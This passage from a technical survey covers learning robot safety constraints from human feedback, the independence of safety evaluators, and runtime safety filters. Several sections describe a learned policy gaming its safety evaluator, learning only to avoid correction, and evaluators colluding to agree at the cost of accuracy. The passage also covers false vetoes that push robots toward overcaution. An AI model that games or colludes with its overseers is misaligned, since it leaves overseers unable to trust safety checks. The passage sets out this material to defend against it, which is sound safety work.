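The method tends to be too cautious. Suppose each segment covers a whole attempt, and 60 of 100 attempts include a touch. The arm's harmless starting position appears in all 100, so its estimate is 0.4 and it receives a cost of 1. Shorter segments reduce this problem but require more labels. The caution also supports a guarantee that any policy within budget on the learned cost is within budget on the true cost, because the learned cost never understates the true one.

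The guarantee fails if the evaluator misses hazards. Suppose the evaluator labels very short segments and notices 30% of touches. Out of 100 segments in which the robot touches the hand, the evaluator then labels 30 unsafe and 70 safe, so the estimated probability that touching the hand is safe is 0.7. Because this is above the cut-off of one half, touching the hand gets a cost of 0, and the fast route would pass even with a budget of zero.

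Chirra and colleagues did not test this, because a script with access to the true cost supplied all their labels. They acknowledge that human feedback is often noisy and recommend experiments with people. In seven of 11 simulated benchmark tasks, their method came within about 80% of the best run of an algorithm that knew the true cost. The evaluator has to label an attempt only if it includes enough situations that are missing from the feedback so far, so requests for labels become rarer as training goes on.

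A separate cost can also be reused. Chirra and colleagues took the cost learned with one simulated robot and used it to train another with a different body, without new feedback. In a task where the robot had to circle inside a boundary, the second robot's violation rate was 0.18%, compared with 0.63% when it trained on the true cost, though its return was lower (2.00 against 2.69). They had left out the first robot's speed and acceleration, so the cost described only hazards in the surroundings. A reward that combined the task with the hazards would be harder to transfer.

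### Learning a limit from corrections

People often react to danger by telling the robot which way to move. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback*, use corrections such as "left" or "right" to learn a safety limit. Their robot uses model predictive control, which means that it plans a short sequence of actions, executes the first one and then plans again. A plan $\xi$ is acceptable if

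$$g_\theta(\xi)=\phi_0(\xi)+\theta_1\phi_1(\xi)+\dots+\theta_r\phi_r(\xi)\le 0,$$

where the features $\phi$ describe the plan and the weights $\theta$ are unknown. For the cup, the features might measure how close the arm comes to the hand and how far the cup tilts.

The software starts with a wide range of possible weights. Xie and colleagues assume that corrections point, on average, toward a better compromise between the task and safety, with safety counting for more as the robot approaches the limit. A push to the left therefore rules out all weights under which moving left would have made the plan worse. The software picks its next weights from near the centre of the remaining range so that any new correction removes much of it. With $r$ unknown weights, each correction removes at least $1/r$ of the remaining volume, which is half for two weights and a fifth for five.

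This makes learning fast. On a swinging pendulum, the method needed an average of 12 simulated corrections, compared with 240 for a method that also used the strength of each correction. If no weights in the starting range fit the person's idea of safety, the estimates drift to the edge of the range, so the software can report the problem. The researchers also tested the method with people in two simulated games and on a real Franka arm that poured water, and report that it needed only tens of corrections.

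Xie and colleagues assume that people correct the robot before it crosses the limit, because correcting a car after it has crashed is pointless. The software therefore treats every correction as evidence that the current plan was still acceptable and discards any weights that would have forbidden it. If an instructor says "left" just after the arm has touched the hand, the software discards the weights that forbid touching it. Later corrections cannot bring those weights back, because the range of possible weights only shrinks. The instructor can press an emergency stop instead, but the algorithm does not learn from it.

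### Choosing what to ask

*Adaptive querying for reward learning from human feedback* (2026) combines several types of feedback. The robot already knows its task and has to learn which actions cause harmful side effects, such as knocking over a vase. It can ask a person to approve an action, correct it, choose the safer of two, or demonstrate a safe one. Software selects the situations where its predictions have been most wrong, and then the type of feedback that is expected to give the most information for the effort involved.

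In the main experiment, 30 people taught a real Kinova arm to deliver a plush toy and a rigid box past obstacles, some of them fragile. A severe collision carried a penalty of 10 and a mild one 5. After training, the robot's average penalty was 3.83. It was 5.00 with an earlier method for choosing the format, 10.50 when the robot always asked for demonstrations, and 11.55 when it asked about random situations. The same people answered in each case, so the robot's choice of questions made a large difference.

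The format also determines what the software can learn from an answer. If both actions in a comparison are unsafe, the person still has to pick one, and the software marks that action as acceptable. After a correction, it marks every action except the one the person provided as unacceptable, including harmless alternatives. It treats a plain disapproval as severe because the person cannot say how bad the action was.

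The method assumes that feedback is accurate, and the researchers list biased feedback as an open problem. The software learns the penalty separately but adds it to the task reward with fixed weights instead of using a budget. This brings back the exchange rate from the start of this section, so a sufficiently valuable shortcut would still outweigh the penalty for a collision.

### Labelling accidents before they happen

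*Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019) describes ReQueST, a method that lets people label accidents before the robot has caused any. It first trains a model on random movements or safe demonstrations to predict what will happen after each action. The software uses this model to create imaginary attempts, and a person labels them before the robot acts on what it has learned.

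ReQueST creates four kinds of attempt:

- Some are attempts on which several reward models disagree, so a label tells them most.
- Some have the highest predicted reward, to expose behaviour that the models wrongly consider good.
- Some have the lowest predicted reward, so that the person sees likely accidents.
- Some are as unfamiliar as possible.

The robot then plans its movements with the finished reward model. In a simple navigation task, it had to reach a goal and avoid a trap. The researchers trained it from one corner of the map and tested it from the opposite corner, near the trap. When trained with methods that learned from its own attempts, the robot had reached the goal without ever encountering the trap, and it crashed in most of the tests. With ReQueST, the simulated user had already seen the trap, and the robot's crash rate fell to 0%.

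Leike and Reddy used the labels to train a single reward model, but a person could label imaginary attempts for safety alone. In the cup example, the instructor could watch a simulated arm hit a simulated hand and mark the contact as dangerous. The prediction model would have to simulate this contact correctly, even though safe demonstrations contain no examples of it. The researchers concede that good prediction models are hard to build for camera images and complex physics. They tested their method only with simulated users, on a two-dimensional map and in a racing game.

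### Two systems with a separate safety cost

Two recent systems apply the constrained approach to vision-language-action models. SafeVLA (2025) trains such a model by trial and error, with a limit on a safety cost. *SafeDojo* (2026) moves the practice into a world model, a network that generates video of what would happen if the robot made a given series of movements. *SafeDojo* reports that one of the SafeVLA policies it compared went through 4,282 unsafe attempts during training. SafeDojo's training data contained 750 unsafe attempts for each group of four tasks, all from a simulator, and practice in the world model added none.

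Two networks evaluate each imagined attempt. A success classifier scores the predicted images. A much smaller safety head, with about a million parameters, takes the current scene and the next eight movement commands and predicts the probability of a collision at every step. The safety cost is the average of the 16 highest probabilities in the attempt, so that a short collision still raises it substantially when most of the movement is safe. If an attempt of 240 steps includes eight steps of certain contact and is otherwise safe, the average is 0.03 over all steps but 0.5 over the worst 16.

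For each situation, the software imagines 16 attempts. It measures how far each attempt's reward and cost lie from the group's averages, in standard deviations, and combines the two:

$$A_i=A_i^{r}-\eta A_i^{c}.$$

Training makes attempts with a high $A_i$ more likely. The update rule above sets $\eta$, with a budget of 0.2 and a step size of 0.05.

The tests used SafeLIBERO, a set of 16 simulated tasks in which a robot arm has to move household objects without touching an obstacle. The table gives results for Level I, where the obstacle stands close to the object. Every method started from the same policy, which was trained to imitate collision-free demonstrations. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, trained on the task reward alone. WMPO and WoVR trained in world models but had no safety cost. The last column, calculated from the other two, gives the share of completed tasks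 that involved a collision.

| Method | Completed | Completed safely | Completions with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 52.12% | 39.00% | 25% |
| PPO | 54.12% | 39.88% | 26% |
| WoVR | 50.62% | 37.62% | 26% |
| WMPO | 60.62% | 44.88% | 26% |
| SafeVLA | 54.25% | 45.00% | 17% |
| *SafeDojo* | 64.50% | 53.25% | 17% |

For the four methods without a safety cost, about a quarter of completed tasks involved a collision. For the two methods with a safety cost, the share was about a sixth. SafeDojo's completions were no safer than SafeVLA's, so its lead came from completing more tasks.

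The advantage shrank on Level II, where the obstacle stood farther away but in the path of the movement. None of the methods had trained on these layouts. SafeDojo completed 49.62% of tasks safely, SafeVLA 49.50% and PPO 43.25%. WoVR, without any safety cost, collided in about 12% of the tasks it completed, the same share as SafeVLA.

The researchers also tested real Franka arms on five tasks with a box in the way, with ten trials per task. WoVR completed 66% of the trials but only 22% safely, so the arm hit the box in two thirds of the trials it completed. Someone who labelled only task completion would have rated WoVR far above SafeVLA, which completed 40% overall and 36% safely. SafeDojo completed 76% overall and 70% safely. The differences are large, but each method had only 50 trials.

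The researchers removed one part at a time and retested on a single simulated task. The safety head, which measures danger, mattered more there than adjusting the weight given to danger. Without the safety head, safe success fell from 48% to 38%. With the safety head but a fixed weight, safe success fell only to 46%, and the completion rate rose from 60% to 68%.

SafeDojo's danger labels came from collisions that the simulator detected, not from an instructor's judgment. On data held back from training, the safety head ranked a randomly chosen contact step above a contact-free one 91% to 97% of the time, depending on the group of tasks. The results therefore show what a fairly accurate safety cost can achieve, and a cost learned from an instructor who misses 70% of touches could perform much worse. The labels also record only whether contact occurred, and *SafeDojo* lists the lack of information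 about force and distance as a limitation. In the cup example, brushing a finger would count the same as striking it.

### Does a separate cost make robots too cautious?

A robot with a strict safety limit may become slow or fail to finish its task. In a simulated car task, for example, a robot using the cautious cost function that Chirra and colleagues learned had an average return of 9.4, compared with 14.3 for the best run with the true cost function. Raising the cost budget by a fixed amount improved the return, but the safety guarantee holds only if the increase is no larger than the amount by which the learned function overestimates the cost, and nobody can know that amount in advance.

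Lindner and colleagues' method is more cautious but gives a firmer guarantee. It permits only behaviour whose average characteristics are a mixture of those in a set of safe demonstrations, so more varied demonstrations give the robot more freedom. The researchers prove that the permitted behaviours are the largest set that can be guaranteed safe from the demonstrations alone, because any behaviour outside that set might break a limit that can't be inferred from them.

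SafeDojo provides evidence that a robot can be safer without being slower. Its Level I attempts averaged 269 steps, compared with 286 for PPO, and it completed more tasks. The researchers explain that collisions can block the arm, loosen its grip or push objects out of place, so avoiding them also helps with the task. This may not apply to contact with people, since brushing someone's fingers would hardly slow the arm. A robot working near a hand will probably have to give up some speed to be safe.

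### Who chooses the budget?

Chirra and colleagues assume the budget is known and argue that this is typical, because the budget represents a predefined limit on acceptable risk. But that limit is often hard to translate into the number the software uses. SafeDojo's budget of 0.2 applies to the average of the 16 highest predicted collision probabilities, so it does not mean one collision in five attempts. Someone responsible for safety would have to run tests to find out how many real collisions it permits.

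Even so, people can discuss a budget more easily than a penalty. A factory's safety officer could accept or reject a limit of one light touch per thousand deliveries, but would find it hard to judge a penalty of 6.7 points per touch without knowing the rest of the reward. The framework also allows several costs with separate budgets, so a designer could set a budget of zero for hard impacts and a small positive one for passing close to a person.

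A zero budget also causes a problem, because false reports count against it. If the instructor wrongly reports a touch on 5% of slow trips, even the slow route exceeds the budget. The penalty for danger would keep rising until the robot learned to avoid anything that might provoke a report, which could mean not moving at all. A budget that allows for false alarms also allows some real touches.

The penalty weight is supposed to adjust itself during training, but its starting value also has to be chosen. In the single-task test in *SafeDojo*, safe success was 38% with a starting weight of 0.1, 58% with 0.2 and 26% with 0.6. *SafeDojo* attributes this partly to short training runs of 20 to 100 updates. With a budget of 0.2 and a step size of 0.05, the weight can fall by at most 0.01 per update, so a run of 20 updates that starts at 0.6 cannot get below 0.4.

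### Limits that hold only on average

A constrained Markov decision process limits the average cost over many attempts. A robot with an average cost of 0.2 might brush the hand lightly on every trip, or strike it hard on a few trips and not touch it on the rest. Discounting can distort the average further. With $\gamma=0.99$, a touch at step 80 counts for 45% as much as an equally painful touch at the start.

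Designers can make the limit stricter by leaving out discounting, or by concentrating on the worst moments of an attempt, as SafeDojo does. They could also limit the average cost of the worst few percent of attempts, much as GAINS compares the lower tails of possible returns. This requires enough dangerous examples to estimate the tail, and instructors tend to miss those examples.

Staying within the budget during training also doesn't guarantee safety afterwards. SafeDojo's policy had a mean predicted cost of 0.101, about half its budget, but a learned safety head made those predictions from imagined video, and the paper cautions that they don't show the real constraint will hold in use. Three of SafeDojo's 38 completed trials on the real arm still involved a collision with the box.

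## How independent the safety evaluator must be

If a robot's scores for task success and danger both come from the same instructor, camera, training labels or neural network, one mistake can make both wrong. For example, SafeDojo's success classifier and safety head both score attempts simulated by a single world model, so if the simulation leaves out an obstacle, neither score is reliable. A safety evaluator is more useful the more often it catches hazards that the task evaluator misses.

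### How often both checks miss a hazard

Suppose an instructor watching the cup-carrying arm on video misses 5% of its dangerous movements, and a safety model that analyses video misses 2%. If their misses are independent, both miss the same dangerous movement in 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.1% of cases.

Now suppose they use the same camera, and 1% of all hazards happen out of its view. Both miss all of these. If the overall miss rates are still $a=5\%$ and $b=2\%$, the share $h$ of hidden hazards accounts for one percentage point of each. Assuming that the remaining misses are independent,

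$$P(\text{both miss})=h+\frac{(a-h)(b-h)}{1-h}=0.01+\frac{0.04\times 0.01}{0.99}\approx 1.04\% .$$

This rate is about ten times the rate for independent checks. Even an instructor who caught every visible hazard would only reduce it to 1%. The table shows results for different shares of hidden hazards, with the individual miss rates held constant.

| Hazards hidden from the shared camera | Missed by both | Compared with independent checks |
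|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10% | 1× |
| 0.1% | 0.19% | 2× |
| 0.5% | 0.57% | 6× |
| 1% | 1.04% | 10× |
| 2% | 2.00% | 20× |

In the last row, the safety model misses only hidden hazards. The instructor misses all of those too, so the two together catch no more hazards than the safety model alone.

In engineering, a common-cause failure occurs when one fault makes two supposedly independent safeguards fail together. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) describes an aircraft that crashed because a single vibration mode affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

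Safety engineers often describe the problem with a *beta-factor*, $\beta$, which is the share of a component's failures that come from a cause it has in common with its backup. For two similar checks that each miss a fraction $p$ of hazards,

$$P(\text{both miss})\approx\beta p+\big((1-\beta)p\big)^2 .$$

With $p=2\%$, the result is 0.04% if $\beta$ is zero and 0.23% if $\beta$ is 10%. Halving $p$ would cut the first figure to a quarter but the second only to about half. In the camera example, the safety model shares half of its misses with the instructor because of the hidden hazards, so $\beta$ is 50%.

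Developers cannot find the hazards that both evaluators miss by looking for disagreements, because neither evaluator reports them. Statistical estimates can overlook these hazards too. A common method estimates the total number of hazards by multiplying the numbers that two observers found and dividing by the number that both found, which assumes that the observers find hazards independently. If there are 1,000 hazards and the evaluators share a camera, the instructor finds 950, the safety model finds 980, and both find about 940. Together they find about 990 and miss about ten, but the formula also estimates a total of about 990, which would mean that they missed almost none.

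Developers can measure the joint miss rate directly by staging hazards, but they would need about 3,000 staged hazards without a joint miss to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software requires.

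### Separately written programs that failed together

The best-known test of this assumption comes from outside robotics. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the majority's output. Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the project with each other, and every program had to pass 200 random tests.

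The researchers then ran the programs on a million more tests. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 tests, whereas independent failures at the same rates would have produced about 126 such tests. In two tests, eight programs failed at once. Separating the teams geographically did not prevent shared failures, as every common fault in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities.

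About half of the faults affected more than one program. For example, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, some students tested for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also makes a straight line. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone. They also suggest that testing may remove the mistakes peculiar to one programmer and leave the common ones. If so, debugging two robot evaluators on the same test clips could make their remaining errors more alike.

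Some proponents of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and the researchers responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had tested a single application and originally concluded that several versions together may be less reliable than if they failed independently, not that the approach never works.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. Their 48 accepted programs produced 429 coincident failures, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Majority voting among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, mostly by outvoting a few very bad programs. At the 95th percentile, the number of failures fell only from 429 for single programs to 419 for groups of three, because many programs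 made the same geometric mistake.

Trained models can also make the same errors as each other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Pairs of more accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three companies' models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

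These studies show that different authors, companies or programming languages are weak evidence of independence, and that developers should measure joint failures directly. However, none of the studies measured robot safety evaluators.

### One person judging success and danger

An instructor who has just seen the robot deliver the cup may be more lenient about how it did so. A related tendency is *outcome bias*, in which people judge a decision by its result instead of by what the decision-maker knew at the time.

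In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), Aiyer, Kam and colleagues asked 692 people to judge a decision to perform a heart operation with an 8% risk of death. When a physician had made the decision, the average rating on a scale from −3 to 3 was 1.81 if the operation succeeded and 0.45 if it failed. Participants who said that outcomes should not count also showed this bias.

Expertise seems to protect only partly against outcome bias. Lea, Budworth and colleagues (2025), in *Investigators are human too*, showed 212 people reports of hospital incidents in which only the harm to the patient varied. On a five-point scale, participants rated the importance of investigating at 4.73 when the patient died and 4.09 when there was little or no harm. Patient-safety experts showed less outcome bias overall, but they still showed some. According to PsyPost's *Even seasoned pilots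 fall prey to outcome bias*, pilots, regardless of experience, also judged the risk of a decision more favourably when it had turned out well.

*How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) argues that organisations fail to learn from near-misses because they treat them as successes and feel safer afterwards. When a robot arm delivers a cup but passes a centimetre from somebody's fingers, that near-miss can be treated as a success in the same way.

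This evidence is indirect because the medical studies varied whether a patient recovered or came to harm, while a robot's instructor sees whether a job got done. If instructors are similarly lenient when a job succeeds, they would flag a smaller share of close passes as the robot improves. Suppose an instructor flags 80% of close passes in failed deliveries but only 60% in successful ones. When half of the deliveries succeed, the instructor flags 70% of close passes. When 95% succeed, the instructor flags only 61%, so the measured safety cost falls even if the robot passes just as close.

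A simple remedy is to ask raters about danger separately. *Safe RLHF* (2023) tried this with language models. Raters agreed with each other on 69.00% of helpfulness judgements and 66.53% of safety judgements when they made the two separately, compared with 61.65% when they made a single combined judgement. Higher agreement does not necessarily mean greater accuracy, and a rater who answers both questions still knows whether the task succeeded.

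A different person could score danger from a clip that stops before the cup arrives, then watch the ending separately for spills or late contacts. The choice of rater also matters. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), another language-model study, the more consistent raters scored content 13.19 points more harmful on a 100-point scale. Removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. These results are another reason to test safety raters on known hazards, though they do not establish which raters were right.

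### Shared cameras, labels and networks

Adding a second person doesn't help if both people rely on a camera that can't see the hazard, and the problem is worse if the robot's policy relies on that camera too. Suppose glare hides a person's hand from the camera in 100 out of 10,000 deliveries, and the arm hits the hand in 50 of those and in ten of the other 9,900. A safety model that uses this camera and works perfectly except in glare would work in 99% of deliveries but miss 50 of the 60 collisions.

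Large robot models seem vulnerable to this kind of problem. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026), a simulated benchmark for vision-language-action models, reports that changes to the scene's structure or appearance reduce safety far more than ordinary rewording of instructions. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, warns that one perception failure can affect many later actions.

Using a different kind of sensor makes the safety evaluator more independent. Gao and colleagues point out that cameras, joint encoders and touch sensors measure different aspects of the robot and its surroundings, with different errors and delays. Glare that affects one camera might also affect a second camera beside it, despite the different view, but it would not affect a force sensor. A power failure could still disable every sensor on the same circuit.

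Adding sensors to a safety model doesn't help if its training labels repeat the instructor's mistakes. Suppose the model receives force readings, but its labels come from an instructor who saw only the video. The instructor labelled touches that the video didn't show as "safe", so the model learns that a sudden rise in force is harmless. To avoid this, developers can label some of the data by measurement, for example with the dummy hand or the simulated collisions described earlier.

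A safety evaluator can also share a neural network with the policy. *SAFE* (2025) presents a detector that predicts task failures from the internal features of a vision-language-action model. These features contain general information about success and failure, which helps the detector work on new tasks. However, if the network represents a hand as part of the table, the detector may lack the information it needs to raise an alarm.

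Using a different pretrained model helps somewhat. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) combined programs written by language models. Groups of five achieved 44% of the reliability gain that independent failures would have allowed, while groups built from a single model achieved less than 30%.

### Training against the safety evaluator

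Even an evaluator with its own camera, labels and network loses much of its independence once the robot trains against it, because the robot can exploit the evaluator's errors just as it can exploit a reward model's. If the arm tries 100 variations of the fast route, all of which touch the person's hand, and the evaluator wrongly passes two, training will favour those two.

Training against two evaluators makes such a route harder to find but doesn't rule it out. If the evaluators miss dangers independently, at the rates given at the start of this section, about one dangerous variation in 1,000 would get past both. If they share a camera, about one in 96 would. A robot that practises for days could try far more than 1,000 variations.

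*Learning from Runtime Feedback through Failure-Bank Self-Evolution for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) trains a policy on corrections that a safety teacher made while the robot was running. Successful actions that the teacher did not correct serve as reference points for acceptable behaviour. As with takeovers, fewer corrections afterwards could mean that the policy had become safer or that it had only learned to avoid being corrected, and only an evaluator other than the teacher could tell which.

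Developers should therefore keep at least one safety evaluator out of training and use it only for testing. It becomes less independent if they repeatedly test new versions of the policy and choose the one it scores highest, because this also favours behaviour that it wrongly rates as safe.

Training evaluators together can lead to *collusion*, in which they learn to agree at the expense of accuracy, even without communication or intent. Suppose the arm touches the hand in ten clips. An evaluator with a force sensor flags nine of them, and one with a camera flags four of those nine. To make the evaluators consistent, the developers add a training penalty for each disagreement. The camera doesn't show the other five touches, so the easiest way to avoid the penalty is for the force-sensor evaluator to stop flagging them.

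Correct labels would discourage this, because every dropped flag would count as an error. But if the instructor who provided the labels watched the camera's video, those five touches are already labeled safe, and nothing in training counteracts the pressure to agree. A similar problem arises if developers reward a policy and its safety evaluator jointly for uninterrupted deliveries, since the evaluator can then increase its reward by raising fewer alarms.

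The concern that a policy and its safety evaluator could collude when trained together is based on how training works, since published robot experiments on collusion appear to be lacking. Kim and colleagues found a related effect without joint training: a language model used as a judge overrated less accurate models, especially those from its own company, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. To reduce the risk of collusion, developers can train the safety evaluator separately, fix its parameters before training the policy, and leave out any reward for agreement between the two.

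### What full separation costs

Separate evaluators are expensive. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) estimates that writing $N$ independent versions of a program costs around $N$ times as much as writing one, although language models have made each version much cheaper. A robot developer would also have to pay for sensors, staged hazards and people to label them. Knight and Leveson expected most projects to duplicate only their most critical functions. The cup-carrying arm, for example, could have an independent check for contact with people, while the instructor continues to judge spills and breakages.

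An evaluator without knowledge of the task can also misinterpret its measurements. A force sensor may give the same reading when the arm hands someone a cup and when it presses their hand against the table. It does not detect that the cup contains cleaning fluid or that the handle is about to break. An instructor who understands the task may recognise these dangers immediately. Excluding the instructor from safety judgements would make the evaluation more independent but leave some hazards unchecked.

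Knowledge of the task can make an evaluator more accurate, so developers have to weigh accuracy against independence. In the shared-camera example, adding a safety model that misses only 2% of hazards leaves a joint miss rate of 1.04%. With the same instructor, a fully independent check could miss nearly 21% of hazards and produce the same joint rate, because 0.05 × 0.208 ≈ 0.0104. A crude contact sensor may therefore be more useful than a sophisticated model that uses the instructor's camera, provided that the sensor's misses are unrelated to the instructor's.

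This favours adding a simple independent check while keeping the knowledgeable instructor involved in safety judgements. The instructor can list the hazards that the other evaluator should cover, but any hazard missing from the list becomes a new weakness that both evaluators share.

### When the evaluators disagree

With two evaluators, developers need a rule for conflicting verdicts. Under a *safety veto*, either evaluator can stop the robot or mark an attempt as unsafe, and success at the task cannot override that verdict. The table compares different rules on 10,000 deliveries, 100 of them dangerous, using the shared-camera miss rates. It also assumes that the instructor wrongly stops 1% of safe deliveries, that the safety model wrongly stops 2%, and that these false alarms are independent.

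| Rule | Dangerous deliveries missed (of 100) | False stops (of 9,900) |
|---|---|---|
| Instructor alone | 5 | 99 |
| Safety model alone | 2 | 198 |
| Either can stop the robot | 1 | 295 |
| Both must agree to stop it | 6 | 2 |

Letting either evaluator stop the robot catches the most hazards, but three out of four stops are false. If only one delivery in 1,000 were dangerous, about 97% of stops would be false, and operators might start overriding them. Requiring both evaluators to agree before a stop nearly eliminates false stops but misses more hazards than either evaluator would alone.

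Automated judges can also be stricter than people. In *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026), a language-model study, human annotators changed 11.33% of an automated judge's "unsafe" verdicts to "safe", but disagreed with fewer than 2% of its "safe" verdicts. The sample had only 152 responses, and the annotators were three of the paper's authors. False vetoes during training could make a robot too cautious, just as false reports of touches do.

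A majority vote among three or more evaluators can overrule the only one that noticed a danger, just as it can with instructors' labels. A language-model benchmark gives an idea of how often the minority is right. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was correct on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. Letting any evaluator veto an action would prevent dangers that only one noticed, but it would also block safe actions whenever one evaluator wrongly judged them dangerous.

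Developers can make a veto less disruptive by matching the response to the danger. A single warning of a possible close pass might only slow the arm, while a sensor reading that shows contact would stop it at once. Someone other than the instructor could then check the recording against data from a different sensor before anyone changes the label.

Vetoes work best when the system has a safe state to fall back on. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that switched the signals to red when its two programs disagreed. On the Airbus A310, a lasting disagreement between two programs disconnected the slat and flap controls, and backup procedures let the aircraft continue and land safely. But a robot arm that stops while pressing on someone's hand will keep pressing, and one that lets go may drop a hot drink on them. Developers therefore have to decide in advance what the arm should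 do after a veto, such as backing away slowly with the cup upright, and test that movement too.

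## Runtime checks that do not depend on the instructor

A safety filter checks each action that a robot's learned policy proposes while the robot is working. The filter is simpler than the policy and tests the action against a fixed rule, then passes it on, changes it or stops it. Ideally the filter has its own sensors and receives none of the instructor's scores. If an instructor has rewarded a shortcut that brushes somebody's hand, the policy will propose it, but the filter can slow the arm before it reaches the hand. People still have to choose the rule and the minimum distance.

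### Switching to a backup controller

In the Simplex design, the robot has a second controller that is worse at the task but safer. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, give a switching rule that in simplified form is

$$a_{\text{executed}}=\begin{cases}a_{\text{policy}} & \text{if the predicted next state is in } S_{\text{safe}},\\ a_{\text{backup}} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

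$S_{\text{safe}}$ includes only states from which the robot can still avoid danger. If an arm is moving at full speed toward a hand 1 cm away, its state is outside the set because no brake can prevent the contact. Some filters use a formula for this set that engineers worked out in advance, and others run a simulation at every step. In a test on a simulated pendulum, Hamilton and colleagues' filter predicted the result of the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the backup controller, and switched to that controller if the predicted motion tipped the pendulum too far at any point.

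Suppose the cup-carrying arm moves at 0.5 m/s, receives ten commands a second, can brake at 2 m/s² and must stay 20 cm from the hand. One more command takes it 5 cm closer, and braking takes another $0.5^2/(2\times 2)=0.0625$ m, so the filter has to brake when the arm is closer than 31.25 cm. If braking harder than 1 m/s² would spill a full cup, the arm has to brake at half the rate, which doubles the braking distance and raises the threshold to 37.5 cm.

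A closely related idea is shielding, which *Enhancing Safety in Learning from Demonstration Algorithms via Control Barrier Function Shielding* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes as verifying that each action keeps the robot within a predefined set of safe states. Some shields remove unsafe actions before the policy chooses. The Blocker in the Atari experiments by Saunders and colleagues also replaced unsafe actions, but it had learned which actions were unsafe from a person's decisions.

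### Control barrier functions

A Simplex filter does nothing until the last moment and then takes over completely. A control barrier function allows a gentler correction. It is a function $h$ of the robot's state that is positive when the robot is safe, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. For the cup, $h$ can be the distance to the hand minus the minimum distance:

$$h=d-d_{\min}.$$

The filter accepts only actions that satisfy

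$$\frac{dh}{dt}\ge-\alpha h ,$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The left side is how fast the safety margin is changing, so the condition limits how fast the margin may shrink, and the limit tightens as the margin gets smaller. With a minimum distance of 0.2 m and $\alpha=2$ per second, an arm 0.5 m from a resting hand has a margin of 0.3 m and may approach at $2\times0.3=0.6$ m/s. At 0.25 m it may approach at only 0.1 m/s, and at 0.2 m it may not come any closer.

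If the arm always approaches at the highest permitted speed, the margin follows $h(t)=h(0)\,e^{-\alpha t}$. A margin of 30 cm shrinks to about 4 cm after one second and 0.5 cm after two, but never reaches zero. A robot that starts with a positive margin and always satisfies the condition is therefore mathematically guaranteed to keep a positive margin.

When the policy proposes an action that breaks the condition, the filter looks for the closest action that satisfies it:

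$$a_{\text{safe}}=\arg\min_{a}\|a-a_{\text{policy}}\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac{dh}{dt}\ge-\alpha h .$$

Suppose the arm is 0.25 m from the hand, and the policy commands it to move at 0.4 m/s toward the hand and 0.3 m/s sideways. The filter cuts the speed toward the hand to 0.1 m/s and leaves the sideways speed unchanged, so the arm moves past the hand and can still reach the tray.

The hand may also move. If it approaches the arm at 0.3 m/s from 0.25 m away, the condition requires the arm to retreat at 0.2 m/s. People can easily move a hand faster than a robot can back away, and in that case no action satisfies the condition.

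The choice of $\alpha$ also affects how hard the arm must brake. An arm that follows the limit exactly has to brake at $\alpha$ times its current speed, which is 1.2 m/s² for $\alpha=2$ at 0.6 m/s. With $\alpha=10$, the arm could still approach at 0.5 m/s when only 5 cm of margin remained, but would then have to brake at 5 m/s². Unless the designers included braking in the calculation, an arm with weaker brakes would break the limit even though every command had looked acceptable.

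### What a 10 cm sensing error does

The guarantee applies to the distance the filter gets from a sensor. The table shows the highest permitted speed toward the hand, in metres per second, when the sensor is correct and when it overestimates or underestimates the distance by 10 cm.

| True distance | Correct reading | Reads 10 cm too far | Reads 10 cm too near |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 m | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
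| 0.30 m | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.25 m | 0.1 | 0.3 | Retreat at 0.1 |
| 0.20 m | 0 | 0.2 | Retreat at 0.2 |
| 0.10 m | Retreat at 0.2 | 0 | Retreat at 0.4 |

If the sensor overestimates the distance to the hand by 10 cm, the arm approaches at three times the correct speed when it is 0.25 m away and can settle 10 cm from the hand, half the intended minimum. The filter calculates a positive margin throughout, so it raises no alarm. An error of 20 cm would let the arm reach the hand.

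Designers can add the largest expected sensor error to the minimum distance. If the minimum is 30 cm and the sensor overestimates the distance by 10 cm, the arm still stays at least 20 cm from the hand. But if the sensor underestimates it by 10 cm, the arm has to stay 40 cm away and may be unable to reach the tray. The margin does not help if the sensor misses the hand altogether.

### Speed-and-separation monitoring

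Industrial robots that work near people without a fence often use an older rule, speed-and-separation monitoring. Scanners or cameras measure the distance to the nearest person, and the robot slows down or stops when that distance falls below a protective distance $D$. In simplified form,

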